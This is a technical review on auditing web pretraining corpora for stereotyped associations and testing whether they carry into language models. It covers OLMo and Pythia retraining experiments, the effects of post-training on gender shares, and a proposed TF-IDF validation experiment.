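Of the usual checks, only reading passages can distinguish those that assert a stereotype from those that refute it. The auditor should draw websites at random and then one passage from each, so that a single site's template can't fill the sample. If 30 of 100 passages assert the stereotype, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 21% to 39%, which is precise enough for most decisions. Two people should read each passage, because they may disagree about irony and quotation. If a language model does the reading instead, the validity of its judgments also has to be checked. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as judges.

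Comparing within topics controls for differences in subject matter. The auditor calculates each group's mean separately for health pages, news pages and so on, then averages the results with the same topic weights for every group. If the gap disappears, the mix of topics produced it. But this comparison can also hide a difference that people may object to, such as writers mentioning women mostly on pages about health and family.

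Control terms show whether an association is specific to the group and how large a score has to be to matter. An auditor could add "vegetarian" to the religious terms. If "dating" scored as high for "vegetarian" as for "jewish", the association would have little to do with religion. Pairs such as "tuesday" and "thursday" would supply the missing threshold. If their lists often contained centred scores of 0.003, the same score for "young" and "women" would be unremarkable.

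None of these checks fully accounts for reporting bias, which requires outside figures on how common something really is. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal what the writer expected. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people in crashes often get hurt. Similarly, "He's old but quick" implies that old people are slow. An auditor could search for group terms followed by "but", though only in text that still has its stop words.

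| Objection | Most useful check | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A few websites supply the score | Resampling whole websites | Whether one company runs many of the sites |
| The text condemns the stereotype | Reading sampled passages | How a model learns from such text |
| The topic supplies the words | Comparing within topics | Whether the mix of topics is itself a bias |
| The word is common near any such term | Adding control terms | Whether the remaining difference does harm |
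| Writers report the unusual | Outside statistics and "but" sentences | Links for which no statistics exist |
| The regularity is true | Outside statistics and reading | Whether it is fair to apply it to individuals |
| Rare abuse doesn't affect the mean | Searching the whole corpus for slurs and known hate sites | Abuse in ordinary words on unknown sites |

Reading a random sample doesn't solve the last problem either. If an auditor reads 100 passages and finds no abuse, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which would be 3,000 of the 100,000 pages in the hate forum example.

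## Whether associations in the corpus reach the model

A base model learns about people from its pretraining text, so if it tends to write about nurses as women, the reason is almost certainly in the corpus. But the model may not pick up the associations an auditor counts, and those it does pick up may not survive post-training. Most of the evidence on both questions concerns gender and occupations, which are easy to count and to compare with labour statistics.

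### Comparing counts with what the model writes

Researchers can seldom compare a corpus with a model trained on it, because few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its OLMo models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares OLMo 7B with its corpus, Dolma, which has three trillion tokens.

For each of 220 occupations, the team took 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it and counted the male and female words, such as "he", "uncle" and "she", in the same sentence as the occupation. They then gave the base model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and had it continue each one 50 times under each of four sampling settings, which produced about a million texts. They classed a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male in the opposite case. They discarded texts with both or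 neither.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male words in Dolma. Across occupations, the female share in the base model's output correlated closely with the female share in Dolma, but it was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, because Dolma already underrepresents women.

The results look more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each sector's existing gender skew, which is what the word "amplification" may suggest. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors and rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points. In personal care, which leans towards women in Dolma, the shift brought the model closer to an even split.

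Part of the shift may come from the way the team counted. In the corpus they counted every gendered word, but in the output they counted whole texts and dropped the mixed ones, which raises the majority gender's share. If 30% of the gendered words near an occupation are female, and each text contains two such words chosen independently, then 9% of the texts are entirely female and 49% are entirely male. Without the mixed texts, women's share is 9/58, or 16%, although 30% of the words are female. The real effect must be smaller, since most of the gendered words in a short text refer to the same person. Applying the same rule to Dolma passages of the same length would show how much of the 8.5-point shift remains.

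*Cross-Care*, by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, looks at diseases instead of occupations, using the Pile. Thaler and colleagues count it among the first studies to link pretraining data directly to a model's bias, but point out that its corpus is limited and that such studies mostly examine associations inside the model, not the text the model writes. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) also measures which groups appear with which diseases in common training datasets, and compares the results with GPT-4's output and with the diseases' actual prevalence in the United States. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so a match with GPT-4's output could not show that the model learned the association from those datasets.

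Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. They trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on CC-100, on Wikipedia and on a mixture of the two, for a total of 12 models. They ran two tests on each model, mirroring the pronoun counts and sentiment scores they had used to compare the corpora. The first compared the probabilities a model assigns to "he" and "she" in sentences like "she is a nurse", after correcting for the probabilities it assigns when the occupation is hidden. The second had the model fill in the blank in phrases like "Muslim people are ___" and scored the sentiment of the 20 most likely words.

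The sentiment of the models' completions matched that of their training corpora. Models trained on CC-100, the more negative corpus, gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on the mixture fell in between. Larger models also tended to give more negative completions. As with the corpora, the team would have needed a comparison with phrases such as "tall people are ___" to show that the difference was specific to identity groups.

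The gender results are less clear. As the models grew, the gap between the pronouns widened slightly for Wikipedia and seemed to narrow for CC-100. This fits the finding that Wikipedia pairs a few occupations with men more than CC-100 does, but for most occupations the two corpora hardly differ. The model results appear in charts without averages, so the size of either effect is hard to estimate. The models were also small and trained for only 8,000 steps.

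*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) gives reason not to expect too much from any such comparison. It tested whether models recommend opioids at different rates for different patients, using models trained on FineWeb, on another web corpus and on HC4, a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens. The differences between groups varied with the corpus and the model design, often unpredictably. Models trained on HC4, for example, prescribed too little for elderly patients, which would have been hard to predict from a list of the words that appear near "old".

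### Changing the text and retraining

A match between corpus counts and a model's behaviour can't show which feature of the text the model learned from. Pages that put "nurse" near "she" probably also contain more women's names, more mentions of husbands and more photo captions describing women. If the model writes about nurses as women, any of these features could be responsible, and the count of "she" might only correlate with the real cause. To find out, researchers have to change one feature, leave the rest of the text alone and train the model again. If the model's behaviour changes, that feature was a cause, though perhaps not the only one.

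*Pythia* (2023), by Stella Biderman and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind. Pythia is a set of models with public training data and many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Starting from a checkpoint, the team repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and also tried changing the last 21% for the 1.4-billion model.

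They tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions, and on WinoBias, which uses sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" to measure whether a model links pronouns to occupations according to stereotype. The swap reduced the measured bias at every model size. It reduced bias most in the larger models, which had more bias to begin with, and the largest model ended up favouring the anti-stereotypical answers.

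This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect how a model links gender to occupations. It doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence, though, because the team changed pronouns everywhere, including on pages that mention no occupation. The retraining data therefore had far fewer masculine pronouns overall.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower version on OLMo 2. They picked WinoBias sentence pairs in which a checkpoint of the model got the stereotypical version right and the other wrong. They then took the training text from just before that checkpoint, found the documents that mention the occupations in those pairs, and switched the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender, so "he" became "she" for a mostly male occupation. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and the 7-billion one for 150.

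The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female occupations. The smaller gap for female occupations rules out the possibility that the models had just become more inclined to choose "she". The team trained three times on each version of the text, including the original, because even identical runs gave different results. They attribute this to the way training is divided among processors.

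Both teams tested their models right after training on the altered text, when its influence was probably greatest, so neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts. An association that appears throughout the corpus might have a larger effect than one that appears only in the last few billion tokens, and the effect of an edit made early in training might fade as training continues.

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, which gives a better idea of how much co-occurrence explains. They took facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced every document in the preceding stretch of text that contained both names, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document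 containing either name, which was 17% to 44% of the text, the model didn't learn the facts at all. Neither replacement had much effect on accuracy for other facts.

So co-occurrence did contribute to learning, but much of what the model learned came from elsewhere, possibly from earlier text or from combining documents that each mention only one of the names. If social associations work the same way, removing every page that contains both "jewish" and "dating" from one part of FineWeb would weaken a model's association between them but not erase it.

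A developer who finds an unwelcome association could try to remove it before training. Udagawa and colleagues tested this on their Common Crawl sentences, using the regard labels. For every group, they discarded negative sentences until no more than 1% of the sentences about that group were negative. Over 20% of the sentences about white people were negative at first, so the team must have removed about 96% of those.

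| Group and word | Probability of the word afterwards, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| "white", "supremacist" | 19% |
| "white", "racists" | 18% |
| "arab", "terrorist" | 46% |
| "arab", "assaults" | 26% |
| "arab", "generosity" and "hospitality" | up to 112% |

The positive words rose because fewer sentences remained. If every sentence with "generosity" survived, a rise to 112% means the team kept about 89% of the sentences about Arabs. In that case, about 41% of the sentences with "terrorist" also survived (0.46 × 0.89), presumably because the classifier had labelled them neutral or positive. Some of these may reject the stereotype, which would be a reason to keep them. The method keeps one of the team's examples, a sentence saying that not every white person is racist, but it would probably drop a factual report of a racist attack by white men.

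These are changes in the corpus only. Udagawa and colleagues didn't train a model on the balanced text, because of the cost. The pronoun experiments make it likely that a model would change too, but nobody knows by how much. Unlike swapping pronouns, discarding a tenth of the sentences about Arabs also reduces the amount of text about the group.

### What post-training does to the associations

Most people use models that have been through post-training, after which the link to the corpus can be weak. Ali and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their 12 BERT models to detect toxic comments. Larger models were less likely to flag harmless sentences about a group, whichever corpus they were pretrained on. All 12 still wrongly flagged sentences with "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" more often than other sentences, which the team attributes to the fine-tuning data.

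Thaler and colleagues also tested two post-trained versions of OLMo. The SFT version was trained to imitate example replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version was trained further on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the output was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
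|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Healthcare support | −2.2 | +9.8 | +33.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average over all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Post-training turned a shift towards men into a much larger shift towards women. Occupations still differed, since women gained least in construction and repair, where they had been rarest. Some of the jump between the first two columns may be due to the prompts, because the base model continued unfinished sentences while the other models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a [occupation]."

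Preference training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so its effect depends on the difference between them, and counting words in only one can mislead. In the preference data used for the Instruct version, male words outnumber female ones in both the preferred replies, where the average imbalance was 12.8%, and the rejected ones, where it was 20.4%. An auditor who counted either alone would expect a model that writes mostly about men, but Thaler and colleagues suggest that the difference pushed the model towards women.

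Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested four checkpoints of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The checkpoints wrote 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the narratives. For the rest, a second language model classified the gender OLMo had given the worker. This classifier was right 90.5% of the time on narratives with a stated gender.

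| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Odds are the number of female characters divided by the number of male ones. If the base model made half of its characters women, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. There is strong evidence that post-training as a whole increased the share of women, but weak evidence that each stage after the first added to it, because the intervals overlap a great deal. Post-training preserved the ranking of occupations, as it did in the earlier OLMo model. The odds that the character was a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

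Gadhia and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data, a set of about 2.1 million prompts and replies. It contains 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a ratio of 1.08, far below the 2.31 measured after this stage. Most of the 15 occupations appear more often with men in the data, even though the model shifted towards women. Someone who had only these counts would have predicted a small shift towards women or a shift towards men, not the large shift towards women that occurred.

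One possible reason is that a few thousand stories with female heroes could teach a model how to invent a character, but would barely affect a count over millions of exchanges about code, mathematics and other subjects. Another is that the team took the gender of each occupation from the users' prompts, but developers usually fine-tune a model only on the replies. Fine-tuning can also change which of the patterns it learned in pretraining a model uses. A model that has learned to sound like a careful assistant may draw on the kind of pretraining text in which scientists and doctors are often women, even if the fine-tuning data hardly mentions them.

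This result concerns fine-tuning data. The study did not include a word count of OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so pretraining counts could still help predict the base model's behavior. They can't be enough to predict an assistant's behavior, because post-training changed the odds by a factor of two or three, and counting words in the post-training data didn't explain why. OLMo 3's base model overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, whereas its predecessor, the base model in Thaler and colleagues' study, underrepresented them. The two studies used different prompts, so the corpora may not be the reason for this difference.

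A model can write about women more often and still treat them differently from men, which a count of female characters would not show. When the prompt stated the gender, fine-tuning increased the variety of content in stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations, but in stories about women by only 0.27. After the later stages, the stories about women were no more varied than the base model's.

### Associations that the usual tests miss

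Developers often test assistants for bias with multiple-choice questions, and the best models now get almost all of them right. One version of Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test of this type. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 23 recent models, including leading ones, to write stories, and collected about 650,000 in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which others the model supplied.

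Le Jeune and colleagues kept pairs of characteristics that occurred together significantly often and at least twice as often as expected, then asked 247 people in Britain which pairs reinforce a harmful stereotype. All 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs each. Twelve tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance, and ten tended to make rich characters Jewish. The researchers suspect that such patterns come from similarities in the models' pretraining data and post-training methods, but they didn't examine any corpus.

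The Jewish banker is an old stereotype, but the FineWeb audit gave little reason to expect it, since dating words dominate the list for "jewish". The adverts may hide the stereotype in the scores. Models may also learn it from a modest number of pages that state it outright, or from other corpora. Le Jeune and colleagues used the ratio whose logarithm is PMI, so an auditor could calculate the same ratio for FineWeb and compare the two directly.

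An association can also exist inside a model without appearing in what it writes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an association in three small instruction-tuned models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for sentences by self-described experts and self-described novices. They used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction representing expertise. They could then measure how far the activations pointed in that direction when a user asked a work question and mentioned being, say, Hispanic or a woman.

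One of the models, Gemma-2-2B, scored White and Black users higher on expertise than Hispanic and Asian users. But the reading level of the answers, which the researchers used as a sign of how expert the model took the user to be, hardly varied with race or gender. Income affected both the expertise scores and the answers. The differences between groups generally shrank when the user also named a relevant profession.

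To test whether the direction matters, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the activations along it while the models judged 111 résumés for a computing job. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 50% of the candidates without any push, 75% when pushed towards expertise, and 25% when pushed the other way. So the model uses this direction in decisions, and a difference that doesn't show up in one task could affect another. The experiment doesn't show that the differences between groups are large enough to change a hiring decision by themselves, and it doesn't trace them to any text.

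This gives a corpus auditor reason not to dismiss an association just because the finished assistant passes a bias test, but it doesn't show that the model retains a hidden association for every word on a group's list.

### Testing whether TF-IDF scores predict anything

None of these studies tested whether TF-IDF scores predict a model's behaviour. They counted words in sentences or documents, measured sentiment or edited the text directly. It is therefore an open question whether FineWeb's centred scores predict it.

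The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues. They used BM25, a search formula related to TF-IDF, to find the training documents most relevant to exam questions that OLMo 2 had just learned to answer. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question and retrained the model. For comparison, they repeated this with DPR, which uses a neural network to match texts by meaning. The table shows accuracy on those questions.

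| Model size and test | Original text | Without the BM25 documents | Without the DPR documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Removing the BM25 documents hurt performance more in all six cases. A formula based on word frequencies can evidently find text that a model learns from, and here it did so better than a more sophisticated method. But this result may not carry over to the FineWeb audit, because BM25 ranks documents for a question while the audit ranks words for a group, and the experiment tested answers to science questions rather than how a model portrays people.

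A direct test could use the same approach:

1. Take a model with public checkpoints and training text, such as OLMo 2, and compute centred scores for the text between two checkpoints.
2. Before looking at the model, choose 200 pairs of a group term and a word. Half should have high centred scores and half should have scores near zero, with equally common words in both halves.
3. Have the later checkpoint write several thousand pages that begin with a sentence containing each group term. Score these pages in the same way, using the IDF values from the training text.
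4. Check how well the scores in the training text predict the scores in the output, and whether PMI or a plain count does better.
5. For a random half of the high-scoring pairs, replace the pages that contribute most to the score with pages that contain the group term but not the word. Retrain from the earlier checkpoint several times, and compare the output with that of models retrained on the original text.

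The fourth step needs a comparison with another corpus. "Young" is associated with "school" in most English text, so scores from Wikipedia might predict the model's output just as well as scores from the audited corpus. If they did, the scores would reflect a pattern in English generally, and auditing this particular corpus would add little.

The fifth step also needs a control, because replacing pages can change the mix of topics. The researchers could replace an equal number of random pages that contain the same group term. If the centred score measures something the model learns from, the associations should weaken for the edited pairs and stay about the same for the others. The weakening should also be greater for pairs whose scores fell more after the edit.

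A variation on this experiment could settle whether to count documents or words. In the invented collection, "dating" is concentrated on ten of group A's pages but scattered across half of group B's. Researchers could reproduce both patterns in the training text with an unusual but harmless word, using it the same number of times for each group. If the model linked the word more strongly to the group with scattered mentions, auditors should prefer scores that count documents. If it linked the word more strongly to the group with ten repetitive pages, that would favour counting words, and it would also mean that a single dating company can shape what a model associates with a religion.

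The main practical limit is the number of pages, since the text between two checkpoints may contain only a few million. That would be enough to test "man" or "christian", but for a rare term like "non-binary" the researchers would have to retrain on a much longer stretch of text. They would also need to repeat the third step after post-training, because a score that predicts the base model well may predict the assistant poorly.
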